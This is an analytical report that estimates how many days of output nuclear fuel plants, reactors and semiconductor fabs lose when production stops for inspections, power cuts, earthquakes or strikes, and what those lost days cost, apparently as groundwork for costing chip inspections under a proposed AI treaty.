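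Plants that make fuel from plutonium or highly enriched uranium probably lose the most time. According to the 1985 survey, they take two to four full inventories a year, each after a clean-out. If each inventory stopped production for three to five days, as at an ordinary fuel plant, they would lose 6 to 20 days a year, including any counts the operator would have done anyway.

Taking a full inventory every four weeks, in line with the IAEA's target for detecting missing plutonium, would stop these plants far more often. The IAEA accepted in 1980 that frequent inventories could seriously hamper a plant, and planned to assess the amount of material in other ways between inventories. At plutonium fuel plants, inspectors examine one stage of the process at a time, during natural breaks where possible, and keep their own records of what moves between stages.

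### Limits on interference, and who pays

Treaty rules also aim to limit disruption. Hanks explains that under Article 4 of the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards should avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. Article 76 of the US agreement requires the IAEA to keep the number, intensity and duration of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Operators can use these clauses to object to needless delays, but the clauses don't protect them from stoppages that inspectors need. Hanks, who worked for the NRC, acknowledges that interference from safeguards affects the efficient operation of commercial plants.

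Operators can recover some unusual costs. Under the US NRC's rule *Expenses*, the IAEA reimburses extraordinary expenses that result from its specific request, if it agreed to do so beforehand. It also pays for extra measurements or samples that an inspector requests. A yearly inventory is routine and expected, so a fuel plant probably couldn't bill the IAEA for lost production.

The best-known estimate of what safeguards would cost American companies dates from 1979, the year before the US agreement came into force. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Estimated Incremental Costs for NRC Licensees to Implement the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* drew on a survey of 25 licensees, more than 20 of which supplied estimates, mostly by telephone. It estimated a one-time cost to the industry of $1.9 million to $7.2 million and a yearly cost of $0.5 million to $1.4 million for accounting and reporting.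 Inspections would add $80,000 to $160,000 a year, assuming that the IAEA carried out only a limited number.

Companies gave their estimates as working time, money or both. The published totals have no category for lost production, so plants could lose output even though the inspection figure is low. The totals are also forecasts, made before the companies had any experience of inspections under the agreement.

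Current US figures cover even less, because they count only paperwork. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* (2026) estimates that licensees spend 4,026 hours a year on paperwork under the safeguards rules, at a cost of about $1.28 million. The IAEA has selected four of the 256 eligible licensees, and the NRC expects a fifth to join them. Nearly all the hours are for keeping accounts at those five, which each spend 780 hours, or about $247,000, a year. In 2014, according to Hanks, the four US plants that reported to the IAEA (three fuel plants and an enrichment plant) weren't subject to its inspections, so they did the paperwork without having to stop for an IAEA inventory check.

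### Methods that replace stoppages

Once inspectors have weighed and sampled a cylinder of uranium, they can seal it and afterwards check only the seal instead of measuring the uranium again. Seals also prevent an operator from having the same container counted in two places during an inventory. Cameras cover larger areas. At a spent fuel pool, inspectors later review the pictures to see whether anyone has brought in the large, heavy container needed to remove a fuel assembly. The IAEA says it designs these measures so that they don't further restrict the movement of material.

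Unattended instruments also measure material as it moves. At reactors that refuel while running, bundle counters register each fuel bundle and check that it gives off the radiation expected of spent fuel. Inspectors can't enter the core, and without the counters they would have no practical way to verify it.

All these methods work best where material moves in large pieces along a few routes. According to the IAEA's 1985 survey, seals and cameras are of limited use at fuel plants because of the nature of the process and the way material flows through it. They therefore help least at the plants where inventories cause the most disruption. Cameras can also break down, and inspectors may then have to establish the inventory again, which takes 2 or 3 inspector-days at a light-water reactor and up to 30 at a reactor that refuels while running.

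For plants that move nuclear material often, the IAEA has developed short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly sends information on stock, production schedules and shipments to a secure electronic "mailbox" and keeps each batch in place for an agreed period. Inspectors may arrive at any time during that period, open the mailbox and compare the declaration with what they find. Because the operator can't predict which batches they will check, a false entry is risky even if inspectors come only a few times a year.

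The IAEA's 2014 guide says this approach can lead to fewer and shorter inspections, especially at fuel plants, but doesn't give the number of days saved. Goods also have to wait before they move on, and the volume of data can be hard to manage. The wait delays deliveries, but the lines can keep running as long as there is room to store the goods.

Fewer interim inspections would probably save less in production than in inspectors' time. At the medium-sized fuel plant in the 1985 survey, interim inspections took 40 inspector-days a year. Halving them would free 20 inspector-days but add no output if the lines were already running during those visits. The big stoppage comes from the full inventory, which operators are still expected to take under the 2014 guide. Better advance lists, more inspectors and faster measurements would do more to shorten that stoppage than fewer interim inspections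 would.

### Days lost compared with the assumed two

If "a few days" means three to five, one or two inventories a year stop production at an ordinary fuel plant for a total of 3 to 10 days. Where the operator or the national regulator would require the same inventories anyway, safeguards add only the extra wait for inspectors. The Windsor visit suggests that this wait is up to a day each time, or 0 to 2 days a year. The upper figures in the table assume that the plant would never have stopped for an inventory without safeguards.

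| Facility | Production stop around the inventory | Days a year lost to safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor | About six weeks, for refuelling and maintenance | 0, or about 1 if inspectors delay the restart |
| Reactor that refuels while running | None | 0 |
| Ordinary fuel plant | 3 to 10 days a year | 0 to 2 if the counts would happen anyway, up to 10 if not |
| Plutonium fuel plant | 6 to 20 days a year | 0 to 20, depending on which counts would happen anyway |

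None of these sources gives a measured figure for output lost to safeguards, so these ranges are based on 1980s practice and a few assumptions about timing. A large plant that stopped for the longest inspection Baker quotes would lose 14 days at one inventory, more than the table allows for an ordinary fuel plant in a whole year. Restarting could add to any of the figures for fuel plants, because the early stages of the process have to run for a while before the plant produces finished fuel.

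Two days a year is therefore a reasonable guess for a fuel plant, but too high as an average for all facilities. In the IAEA's 1985 count, about 46 of roughly 400 facilities were fuel, conversion or reprocessing plants. If each lost ten days a year and the other facilities lost none, the average would be about 1.2 days. For the average to reach two days, each of these plants would have to lose about 17.

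Baker also applied the two days to sales of nuclear energy. Reactors make that electricity, and for them the best-supported figure is zero.

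## What a lost day of nuclear power costs, from one reactor to a whole fleet

Baker's sector share for nuclear energy, 0.4% of GWP, comes from a press report from 2022, a very unusual year for energy spending. The Bloomberg article he cites also ran in Mining Weekly as *Energy costs set to reach record 13% of global GDP this year* (2022). It described a forecast by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy that the world would spend more than 13% of its output on primary energy in 2022, up from 6.5% in 2021. The forecast assumed natural gas at $40 to $45 per thousand cubic feet, and European gas prices had risen more than 500% in a year. The article has no separate figure for nuclear energy, and Baker doesn't show how he got 0.4%.

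### Nuclear power's share of world output

Multiplying the electricity that reactors generate by its price is an easy way to check the share. According to the *Executive Summary* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, around 9% of the world's electricity. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours (MWh), the unit in which power stations usually sell electricity.

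The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA, compares wholesale electricity prices in *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. The European Union had the highest average price in 2025, at about $95 per MWh. That was 25% more than in Japan and roughly twice the price in the United States and India. The table applies each price to all the world's nuclear electricity and divides the result by the IMF's figure for world economic output in 2025, $118.2 trillion.

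| Price per MWh | Yearly nuclear sales | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| $48 (United States, India) | $130 billion | 0.11% |
| $76 (Japan) | $205 billion | 0.17% |
| $95 (European Union) | $257 billion | 0.22% |
| $175 (needed to match Baker) | $473 billion | 0.40% |

At wholesale prices, the sector share is between 0.11% and 0.22%, about a quarter to a half of Baker's figure. The amount of electricity counted affects the share much less than the price does. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026) gives the IEA's own total for 2025 as 2,850 TWh, which is probably higher because it includes electricity that the plants use themselves. Using that total would raise each share by about a twentieth.

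The wholesale price is a better measure of the value of nuclear electricity than the retail price, because it is what the power station sells for. A household's bill also covers networks, taxes and fees, which the IEA describes as a large part of the total, and customers go on paying for the networks when a reactor stops. If retail prices averaged twice the wholesale price, a ratio chosen only for illustration, nuclear electricity valued at retail would be worth 0.22% to 0.43% of GWP.

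Baker's 0.4% may have been more accurate for 2022, a crisis year, than it is now. If nuclear sales had moved in line with all other energy spending, a share of 0.4% in 2022 would have been 0.2% in 2021, within the range above. Using 2022 as the base year would then double the estimate, regardless of how long a plant stops.

Even the corrected share describes the wrong plants for most purposes, because fuel plants, not reactors, stop for inventories. Suppose enrichment and fuel fabrication sales together equaled a tenth of the wholesale value of nuclear electricity (again an assumed round number). Those sales would be $13 billion to $26 billion a year, or 0.011% to 0.022% of GWP. If every one of these plants lost ten days a year, the loss would be 0.0003% to 0.0006% of GWP, less than a third of Baker's 0.002%. The electricity supply wouldn't necessarily fall, because light-water reactors refuel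 so rarely that a fuel delivery a few days late needn't keep one from running.

### Three prices for one lost day

A one-gigawatt reactor produces 24,000 MWh in a day at full power. The simplest measure of the cost of an outage day is lost sales, which come to $1.2 million at the American wholesale price and $2.3 million at the European one.

The owner saves very little when a reactor stops. The NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) assumes that a new reactor has fixed operating costs of about $103 a year per kilowatt of capacity and variable costs, excluding fuel, of $2.37 per MWh generated. A one-gigawatt reactor therefore costs about $283,000 a day whether or not it runs, and another $57,000 a day when it does.

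Customers still get their electricity when a reactor stops. Grid operators use the power stations with the lowest running costs first, and the most expensive station they need sets the wholesale price. To replace the reactor's output, they turn to the next cheapest station available, often one that burns gas. The second price for a lost day is the cost of producing this replacement power.

A gas plant's fuel cost per MWh is the amount of gas it burns per MWh multiplied by the price of gas. An efficient new plant in the NRC's model needs 6,300 British thermal units of heat per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 6.3 thousand cubic feet of gas per MWh. With gas at $7 per thousand cubic feet, the fuel costs $44 per MWh, and replacing the reactor's output for a day costs about $1.1 million. At the $40 to $45 per thousand cubic feet that Thunder Said Energy assumed for 2022, it costs $6.0 million to $6.8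 million.

The $1.1 million is close to the lost sales at American prices because the last plant in the queue sets the wholesale price, so that price roughly matches the cost of making one more MWh. When a reactor stops, other plants burn extra gas worth about as much as the reactor would have earned, while the reactor saves a little uranium. For a single reactor, lost sales are therefore a decent estimate of the economy's loss, though perhaps slightly too high.

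The third price applies when there is no replacement power and some users go without. Economists call the damage per MWh the value of lost load. World output gives a crude estimate of it. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so the world produced about $4,100 of goods and services for every MWh it used. If output fell in proportion to electricity use, losing 24,000 MWh would cost $99 million.

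A real shortage could cost less or more than that. A grid operator with some warning can ask factories to cut their least valuable uses first, and some of the work can wait until the next day. A sudden blackout leaves no time for either, and it also spoils goods and stops activities that GWP doesn't count.

| How the reactor's output is valued | One day, one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Lost sales at $48 to $95 per MWh | $1.2 million to $2.3 million |
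| Replacement fuel, gas at $7 | $1.1 million |
| Replacement fuel, gas at $40 to $45 | $6.0 million to $6.8 million |
| No replacement, at average world output per MWh | $99 million |

### The American regulator's estimates

The NRC has published estimates of what it costs to lose one reactor for a day, because it has to weigh the cost of safety rules that would make reactors stop. Its 2021 estimates for 2020 look surprisingly low, ranging from $125 for Prairie Island 2, a small unit in the Midwest, to $69,101 for Millstone 3 in New England.

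The NRC defines "replacement energy cost" as a change in price. Its contractor simulated each regional power market twice, once with all the reactors available and once with a single reactor missing, and took the difference in the wholesale price. The difference was $0.01 per MWh for Prairie Island 2 and $2.36 per MWh for Millstone 3. The daily figures multiply that difference by the missing reactor's own output. They leave out what buyers would have paid for the power anyway, which is nearly all of the wholesale price.

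Later guidance from the NRC, *Replacement Energy Costs*, multiplies the same kind of price rise by the whole region's electricity demand, because everyone in the region pays the higher price. Its worked example adds one day to a planned outage on 15 April 2023 in PJM, a large power market in the eastern United States. The price rises by $0.12 to $0.55 per MWh, depending on the reactor. Multiplying that by the region's forecast demand of 1.34 million MWh gives $160,888 to $737,405. That demand is about 50 times what a large reactor produces in a day, so the result is about 50 times what multiplying by the reactor's output would give.

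Neither version measures the loss to the world economy, because when the price rises, consumers pay the owners of other power stations more for electricity they were already generating. That transfer hardly changes GWP. The NRC's 1997 estimates are closer to the real loss because they came from simulations of production costs, which count the expense of extra fuel but not transfers between Americans.

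The newer figures do show clearly how much timing matters. In the model's results for Texas in 2025, losing a reactor raises the wholesale price by $0.43 per MWh in spring and $2.91 in summer, when air conditioning has already brought most of the spare plants into use. Operators usually schedule maintenance in spring and autumn for this reason, so core inspections that wait for a planned refuelling outage also tend to happen when losing a reactor raises prices less.

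Prices can vary even more within a single day. In France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, wholesale prices were below zero for about 6% of hours in 2025, and a reactor that is off during those hours loses nothing. But during the European heatwaves of June 2026, the gap between the midday low and the evening peak reached $600 per MWh in several markets, according to the IEA.

### When many reactors stop at once

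The NRC's simulations each remove only one reactor, so multiplying their results by the number of reactors in a fleet would underestimate the cost of shutting down the whole fleet. The cheapest spare plants replace the first reactors lost, and more expensive plants have to replace the rest.

The model contains a small test of this, because it assumes that the licences of two large reactors, Comanche Peak 1 in Texas and Seabrook in New England, expire in 2030. Between 2025 and 2030, the effect of losing one further reactor rises from $1.22 to $2.80 per MWh in Texas and from $3.42 to $6.12 in New England. The summer effect in Texas nearly triples, to $8.32. Other things in the model also change over those five years, but the NRC attributes the increase in both regions to the expired licences, since the grid has to replace two reactors instead of one.

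A large shutdown would probably have a bigger effect than such a model can show. The NRC acknowledges that its method may miss price spikes from unexpected outages and doesn't account for extreme weather. The forecasts also date from 2021, and American electricity demand has been growing strongly, partly because of data centres, so there may be less spare capacity than in the model.

Three things push up the cost per reactor as more of them stop:

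- The replacement plants get worse. In the NRC's assumptions, a simple gas turbine burns about 50% more fuel per MWh than an efficient combined-cycle plant.
- The fuel itself can become more expensive, because all the replacement plants are buying it at the same time.
- At some point there are no plants left to start, and the cost of the next lost MWh goes from tens of dollars to thousands.

A rough worldwide calculation gives very different losses for staggered and simultaneous shutdowns. The World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) counts 440 operable reactors, and on an average day in 2025 they generated 7.4 TWh. If inspectors delayed each reactor's restart by one day, with the delays spread over the year, the lost sales would be $355 million to $703 million, or 0.0003% to 0.0006% of GWP. If all the reactors stopped on the same day and nobody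 could replace any of the power, the loss at $4,100 per MWh would be about $31 billion, or 0.026% of GWP.

Coverage is 1 and the effective days lost are 1 in both cases, so the first three factors of the formula are identical. Only the knock-on factor differs, and it is at least 40 times larger in the second case. The second case is extreme, because most grids could replace a good part of the missing power, and any government that agreed to stop its whole fleet for a day would choose one with low demand, such as a mild Sunday in spring. Even so, stopping every plant at once for inspection costs much more than stopping them in turn.

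### France in 2022

Reactor fleets have stopped for inspections before, though for safety rather than safeguards. In 2022, France shut many of its reactors at once to check and repair corroded pipes. The shutdowns came during the energy crisis, when gas prices were at or near the levels that Thunder Said Energy had forecast.

French reactors generated 40 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023 as units came back from the outages of the two previous years, according to the World Nuclear Association. That is as much as five or six one-gigawatt reactors produce in a year at the world's average rate of use. Because this counts only one year of the recovery, the total shortfall at the worst point may well have been larger.

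If France and its neighbours had replaced 40 TWh with power from efficient gas plants at 2022 prices, the fuel would have cost $10 billion to $11 billion. That is about 0.01% of world output that year and five times Baker's estimate of the cost of all nuclear safeguards worldwide. With gas at a sixth of the price, the fuel would have cost less than $2 billion.

So around five-sixths of that bill comes from the price of gas rather than the inspections, and it would be wrong to quote the whole bill as the cost of stopping a fleet. But stopping a fleet also raises the price of gas, because generating 40 TWh takes about 7 billion cubic metres of it, and buying that much in a market that is already short makes gas more expensive for everyone else. Stopping one reactor has too little effect on the gas price to matter.

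The IEA's *CO2 Emissions in 2022* attributes 55 million tonnes of that year's 321-million-tonne increase in global carbon dioxide emissions to offline nuclear plants. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 tonnes per MWh and coal plants about 0.9, so 55 million tonnes corresponds to something like 60 to 140 TWh of replacement power worldwide.

In the second quarter of 2026, after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had cut off nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices, wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year before. Electricity prices in the United States had hardly changed. A 30% rise on the 2025 average would bring the lost sales from one reactor-day in Europe to about $3 million.

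### Japan after 2011

In Japan, waiting to restart reactors cost more than the inspections themselves. Japanese reactors have to stop regularly for safety inspections required by law. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, reactors that had stopped for these inspections weren't allowed to start again, so the fleet shut down one reactor after another. According to ExchangeMonitor's summary of the IEA's figures, restarts in Japan were still adding to the world's nuclear output in 2025, 14 years after the accident.

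A one-gigawatt reactor running at the world average of 83.7% of capacity generates 7.3 TWh a year. At Japan's 2025 wholesale price, shutting it down for a year loses about $560 million in sales, and ten years loses $5.6 billion. The reactor would lose all 365 days each year, rather than the two Baker assumed, even if the inspection itself took only a few weeks.

Long closures also bring costs that a lost day doesn't. *Replacement Energy, Capacity, and Reliability Costs for Permanent Nuclear Reactor Shutdowns*, by VanKuiken, Buehring and colleagues, adds the costs of capacity and reliability to that of replacement energy. Somebody has to build new plants or keep old ones open to cover the gap, and a grid with less in reserve is more likely to fail. For a reactor in PJM that closed in 2023 with 23 years left on its licence, the NRC estimates the present value of the higher prices alone at between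 $1.6 billion and $10 billion. Much of that is again a transfer to other generators.

Safeguards agreements don't normally work this way. Inspectors come, count and leave, and the operator doesn't need the IAEA's permission to restart. The switch-off rule in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to the Japanese case, because it sets no limit on how long the chips stay off.

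## Why a stopped chip factory loses more than the hours it stands still

A reactor that stops for a day loses a day's electricity and can then run much as before. A chip factory can lose far more, because nearly everything of value inside it is an unfinished chip, and an interruption can ruin some of these chips. Its machines also need time before they work accurately again. Baker left these extra losses out of his estimate. International inspectors don't yet stop chip factories, so the evidence comes from stoppages caused by power cuts, earthquakes and strikes.

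### Weeks of unfinished work

A wafer passes through hundreds of steps. Machines coat it with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern, add new material and clean the surface, then repeat most of this for the next layer. A batch can take 45 to 60 days, according to an *Austin American-Statesman* report quoted in Slashdot's *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*. At Samsung's fab in Austin, roughly 700 automatic vehicles carry wafers along 13 miles of ceiling track. Baas cites 4.2 million wafer movements a day for them in engineering lecture slides.

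Fabs run day and night because the equipment costs too much to leave idle. A fab usually can't stop suddenly without damaging at least some of the work in progress (King, 2021, *Texas power failures shut down chip factories*). Some steps have to follow each other within a set time, and Bloomingbit notes that wafers can deteriorate if they wait too long. Many machines also work in a vacuum or at high temperature, so a power failure may ruin the wafers inside.

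Chip production depends on the building as well as the machines. Fans and filters keep dust off the wafers, and other systems hold the temperature and humidity steady. If these systems fail, restoring the right conditions takes at least two or three days, according to Bizhankook's *The Shockwaves the Strike Will Bring to the Semiconductor Market*. Chemicals can also solidify in the pipes, and the operator then has to replace equipment. Once the air is clean again, technicians still have to recalibrate the tools and run test wafers before they can process real ones.

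A fab can lose these conditions even while its own power stays on. In September 2025, a power fault at a gas supplier stopped production for at least a few hours at the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips for other firms. TSMC had to scrap thousands of wafers, according to sources cited in Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona* reports that TSMC confirmed the supplier's outage but not the losses. When a TSMC fab lost grid power in 2021, emergency generators started at once. The company reworked some wafers but scrapped none, according to TechPowerUp.

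### From ruined wafers to effective days lost

A fab's output is finished wafers, so *d* is the number that never appear because of the stoppage, divided by a normal day's number. If only the total is available, that division is enough. To predict *d* for a future stop, it helps to split it up:

*d* = *t* + *r* + *f* × *w*

- *t* is the number of days the fab stands still.
- *r* is the output lost while it restarts, in days of normal output.
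- *f* is the fraction of unfinished wafers that the stop ruins.
- *w* is the number of days a wafer spends in the fab.

The last term makes fabs unusual. Suppose a fab finishes 3,000 wafers a day and each takes 50 days to make. The fab then holds 150,000 unfinished wafers, or 50 days of output, so ruining just 2% of them loses as much output as standing still for a day. If a one-day stop ruins a tenth of the unfinished wafers and the restart takes another two days, *d* is 1 + 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 8 days.

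The stage at which wafers are ruined has little effect on *d*. A wafer near the end of the line has used more material and machine time, so the company writes off more money, but a wafer ruined at any stage leaves a gap in the line, and the later machines stand idle when the gap reaches them. A fab with spare capacity can fill the gap by running faster afterwards. That recovery belongs in the knock-on factor (*k*).

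Companies publish losses in money more often than in wafers. The money figures can include repair costs and may be net of insurance payouts, so dividing them by daily sales gives only a rough check on *d*.

### Austin in 2021

The best-documented long stop, at Samsung's Austin fab in February 2021, is also the closest to a planned one. During a severe winter storm, the city's utility warned Samsung that it was going to cut the fab's power. *Blackouts Affecting Samsung's Texas-Based Line S2 Fab* (2021), by the market research firm TrendForce, describes the shutdown, which began on 16 February, as "planned in advance" and says there were no reports of damaged wafers. TrendForce expected the fab to need at least a week to return to full output.

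Recovery took about six weeks. Production was mostly suspended until 2 March, according to TechPowerUp, and Samsung told investors that the fab reached 90% of normal output on 31 March. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the company estimated the damage at about 71,000 wafers and 300 to 400 billion won ($268 million to $357 million).

Most of the 71,000 wafers were probably ones that Samsung never got to make, although some news reports took the figure to mean that 71,000 were ruined. TrendForce's *Impaired Shipment of Qualcomm 5G RFIC Expected to Lower 2Q21 Smartphone Production* calls the loss of work in progress "minimal" and attributes the damage to the delay in restarting, during which no new wafers went in. A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* also spoke of disruption from "the stopping and recovering of the fab",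 and said the warning had given the company time to prepare.

The dates give a range for *d*. The fab stood almost still for 14 days, then took 29 days to reach 90%. If output rose in a straight line from zero, the fab lost another 16 days of production during the recovery, for a total of 30. If output jumped to nearly 90% straight away, it lost only 3 more, for a total of 17. If 71,000 wafers equal 17 to 30 days of output, the fab would make 71,000 to 125,000 a month, which is plausible for a large fab.

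Two Austin fabs owned by NXP, which makes chips for cars, were offline for nearly a month. NXP estimated its losses at $100 million in revenue and a month of wafer production, so *d* was about 30 there as well.

Advance warning evidently protected the wafers in Austin, but it didn't prevent the losses from idle time and the restart. The *Statesman* report says that restoring a fab can take a week even in the best circumstances, and conditions in Austin were worse because the storm had cut off water as well as power.

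### Power cuts without warning

On 15 June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory and the American company Western Digital jointly made flash memory, which keeps data when a device is off. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash. Shilov (2019) reported in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* that this was believed to be about half of the company's quarterly supply. Half a quarter is about 45 days, or about 5,000 times as long as the power cut.

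The outage damaged machines as well as wafers, and the plants were not expected to return to full production until mid-July. Blocks and Files reported that some machinery still wasn't working properly well after the power came back. If the plants ran at half speed for that month, they lost 15 days of output. The other 30 days of lost output would then be ruined wafers, or half of everything in the building if each wafer took 60 days to make. This split is a guess, but only losses on that scale would explain the total. Western Digital's share of the damage alone cost it as much as $339 million, according to AnandTech's *Western Digital*.

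Samsung lost much less from a longer power cut at its Pyeongtaek fab in March 2018. The cut lasted about half an hour and cost around 50 billion won ($43 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Hwaseong Chip Plant Out of Order for 3 Days*. Early press reports put the damage at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers, or 11% of Samsung's monthly output. TrendForce's *Wafers Affected by Power Outage at Pyeongtaek Fab Totaled 30K* (2018) gives a lower count. Based on the same monthly output, the two counts equal about two to three days of production across all of Samsung's plants. Pyeongtaek was only one of those plants, so it must have lost more days of its own production.

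An outage at Samsung's Hwaseong chip factory, covered by Tom's Hardware, caused a few billion won (a few million dollars) in damage. Although the outage was very brief, Samsung expected to need about three days to inspect and restart the line.

A fab's losses are hard to predict from the length of a power cut. The 13-minute cut cost Western Digital several times as much as the half-hour cut cost Samsung. The losses depend largely on which machines lose power, what is in them at the time and whether backup supplies keep the rest of the plant running.

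### Earthquakes in Taiwan

Earthquakes also stop fabs without warning, but the power often stays on. After the earthquake of 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within 10 hours and all of it before the end of the third day, according to TrendForce. If equipment came back at a steady rate between those points, TSMC lost about 0.7 days of machine time.

TSMC's financial loss suggests a similar figure. The company expected the earthquake to lower its gross margin for the quarter by half a percentage point, mainly because of scrapped wafers and materials, DIGITIMES reported. Half a percent of a quarter's sales is a little under half a day's sales. In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $92 million, after insurance.

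A weaker earthquake on 21 January 2025 did more damage. TSMC (2025) estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, although the fabs had no structural damage and their power and water worked normally. TSMC (2025) reported sales of NT$839.25 billion for that quarter, so the loss equalled 0.6 days of sales.

Estimates of the number of wafers vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives 10,000 to 20,000, compared with normal output of about 37,000 a day, which makes *d* 0.3 to 0.5. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cites higher press estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 at one fab and over 30,000 at another, which together would bring *d* to about 1.6. These values of *d* are averages over the whole company, including fabs that the earthquake barely affected, so the two damaged fabs lost several times as many days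 of output.

The earthquakes don't support the claim in Bizhankook's article that an abnormal shutdown ruins every wafer in process. At 37,000 wafers a day and 50 days per wafer, TSMC had about 1.85 million unfinished wafers in January 2025, and even the higher press estimates of the losses amount to 3% of them. The claim may be closer to the truth for a fab that loses power and clean air together.

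Recovery times after later earthquakes and accidents have varied widely. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) reports that after a magnitude-7.0 earthquake in December 2025, TSMC was close to full output in about two days, while a memory fab with broken quartz tubes in its furnaces needed at least three to five. A recent fatal explosion at Intel's Fab 28 is expected to cost $600 million and disrupt server chip production for six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*.

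### Samsung's strike in 2026

A labour dispute at Samsung this year was more like an inspection in that the company knew the date and kept its buildings running. On 23 April workers held a rally of about two and a half hours, and many took the day off to attend. According to the union, during the night shift that followed, output of chips that Samsung makes for other companies fell by 58% and memory output fell by 18%. Bizhankook's article breaks the union's figures down by line, with one line losing 74% and another 43%.

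If a shift is eight hours, the contract lines lost about 0.2 days and the memory lines about 0.06. Memory production evidently needed fewer people in the short run, or fewer of its workers stayed away. No one reported large numbers of ruined wafers.

The union then announced an 18-day strike from 21 May. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Samsung started to "warm down" its fabs by feeding in fewer new wafers, since each one it had to scrap would cost $20,000. Samsung also gave priority to its most valuable products, according to Tom's Hardware. Asia Economy's *"Customers Could Be Lost"... Samsung Electronics General Strike 'D-6'* reports that at one plant the company took about 15,000 containers with 360,000 wafers out of the automatic transport system, so that they wouldn't get stuck if the system stopped.

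So preparing for a stop reduces output even if the stop never happens, because a fab that takes in fewer wafers this week will finish fewer in a month or two. In this case, a last-minute deal between the two sides prevented the stop, RTÉ reported.

The forecasts for the strike therefore remain untested, and they varied widely. Industry estimates put the loss at about 1 trillion won (about $670 million) for each day that Samsung's fabs stood still. The union argued that 18 days would cost at least 18 trillion. One professor expected direct losses of 10 to 17 trillion, while JPMorgan expected a little over 4 trillion in lost revenue. The largest figure, 100 trillion, included indirect damage such as lost customers.

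At 1 trillion won a day, JPMorgan's forecast equals the loss of about four full days of production over an 18-day strike. This fits what happened in April, when memory output fell 18% below normal. Had it stayed at that level for 18 days, the memory lines would have lost 3.2 days of production. JPMorgan was forecasting reduced production, while the union was forecasting a complete halt.

An analyst at KB Securities estimated that after a complete halt of 18 days, the lines would also have needed two to three weeks to stabilise. If output averaged half its normal level during that time and during a week of winding down, the strike's total loss would have equalled 29 to 32 days of normal output.

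### Warning compared with no warning

| Stoppage | Warning | Interruption | Effective days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | Yes | Two weeks, then four weeks of recovery | 17 to 30 |
| Samsung walkout, April 2026 | Yes | One shift | 0.06 (memory) to 0.2 (contract chips) |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, 2018 | No | 30 minutes | 2 to 3, averaged over the company's flash output |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 | No | 13 minutes | About 45, for Western Digital's share |
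| TSMC, April 2024 | No | Up to three days | About 0.7, averaged over the company |
| TSMC, January 2025 | No | About two days | 0.3 to 1.6, averaged over the company |

Warning clearly helps, but it doesn't explain why some stops cost much more than others. Samsung lost weeks of production in Austin despite having warning, while TSMC lost a day or two at most across the company after earthquakes that came without any. TSMC's fabs still had power and water after the earthquakes, and most of their machines were running again within hours. Austin had neither power nor water for part of the time, and its restart may have cost as much as the stop.

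In the formula, warning mainly lowers *f*, the fraction of wafers ruined. Keeping the building running lowers both *f* and *r*, but neither measure changes *t*.

### What carries over to an inspection

An inspection should therefore do much less damage than most of these cases. The operator would know the date and could move wafers to a step where they can safely wait. It would have no reason to switch off the fans, pumps and gas supplies. A South Korean court order offers a legal model for keeping these on while production slows. Before the strike, the court ordered Samsung's unions to maintain usual staffing for safety systems and the work that protects wafers, according to Asia Economy's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*.

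Inspectors may not need to stop the whole fab either, and stopping one line or one group of machines can lose much less output. For example, a fire in October 2026 hit one of the five sites of Episil-Precision, a Taiwanese company that grows thin crystal layers on wafers. *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* (Huang, 2026) reports that the company expected to restart the lines within two weeks. Even if the site produced nothing in that time, losing under 10% of capacity for two weeks would amount to less than 1.4 days of the whole company's output.

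When only one type of machine is stopped, the loss depends on whether that type limits the fab's output. Suppose a fab's bottleneck is its ten identical lithography machines, which project the patterns. Stopping one for a day loses a tenth of a day's output. Stopping each in turn for a day loses a full day's output in total, the same as stopping all ten at once, but the wafers keep moving and are less likely to wait too long. If the fab has an eleventh machine that it doesn't normally need, stopping the machines one at a time loses no output.

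Inspectors could also come when a machine is already down for maintenance, much as they wait for a reactor's refuelling outage. But a fab that services its machines in turn never has them all open and idle at once, so an inspector who wanted to see every machine during maintenance would have to come back many times or stay for months. Chip makers also don't seem to publish how much output they lose to planned maintenance.

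If an inspection can't share an outage with other work, spare capacity could make up the lost production. In January 2025 TrendForce put TSMC's older production lines at 70 to 80% of capacity. A line at 75% can make up a lost day by running at full capacity for three days. The newest lines, which would interest inspectors of AI chips most, probably have less spare capacity now. TSMC's sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, and Samsung had already sold all the advanced AI memory it could make this year.

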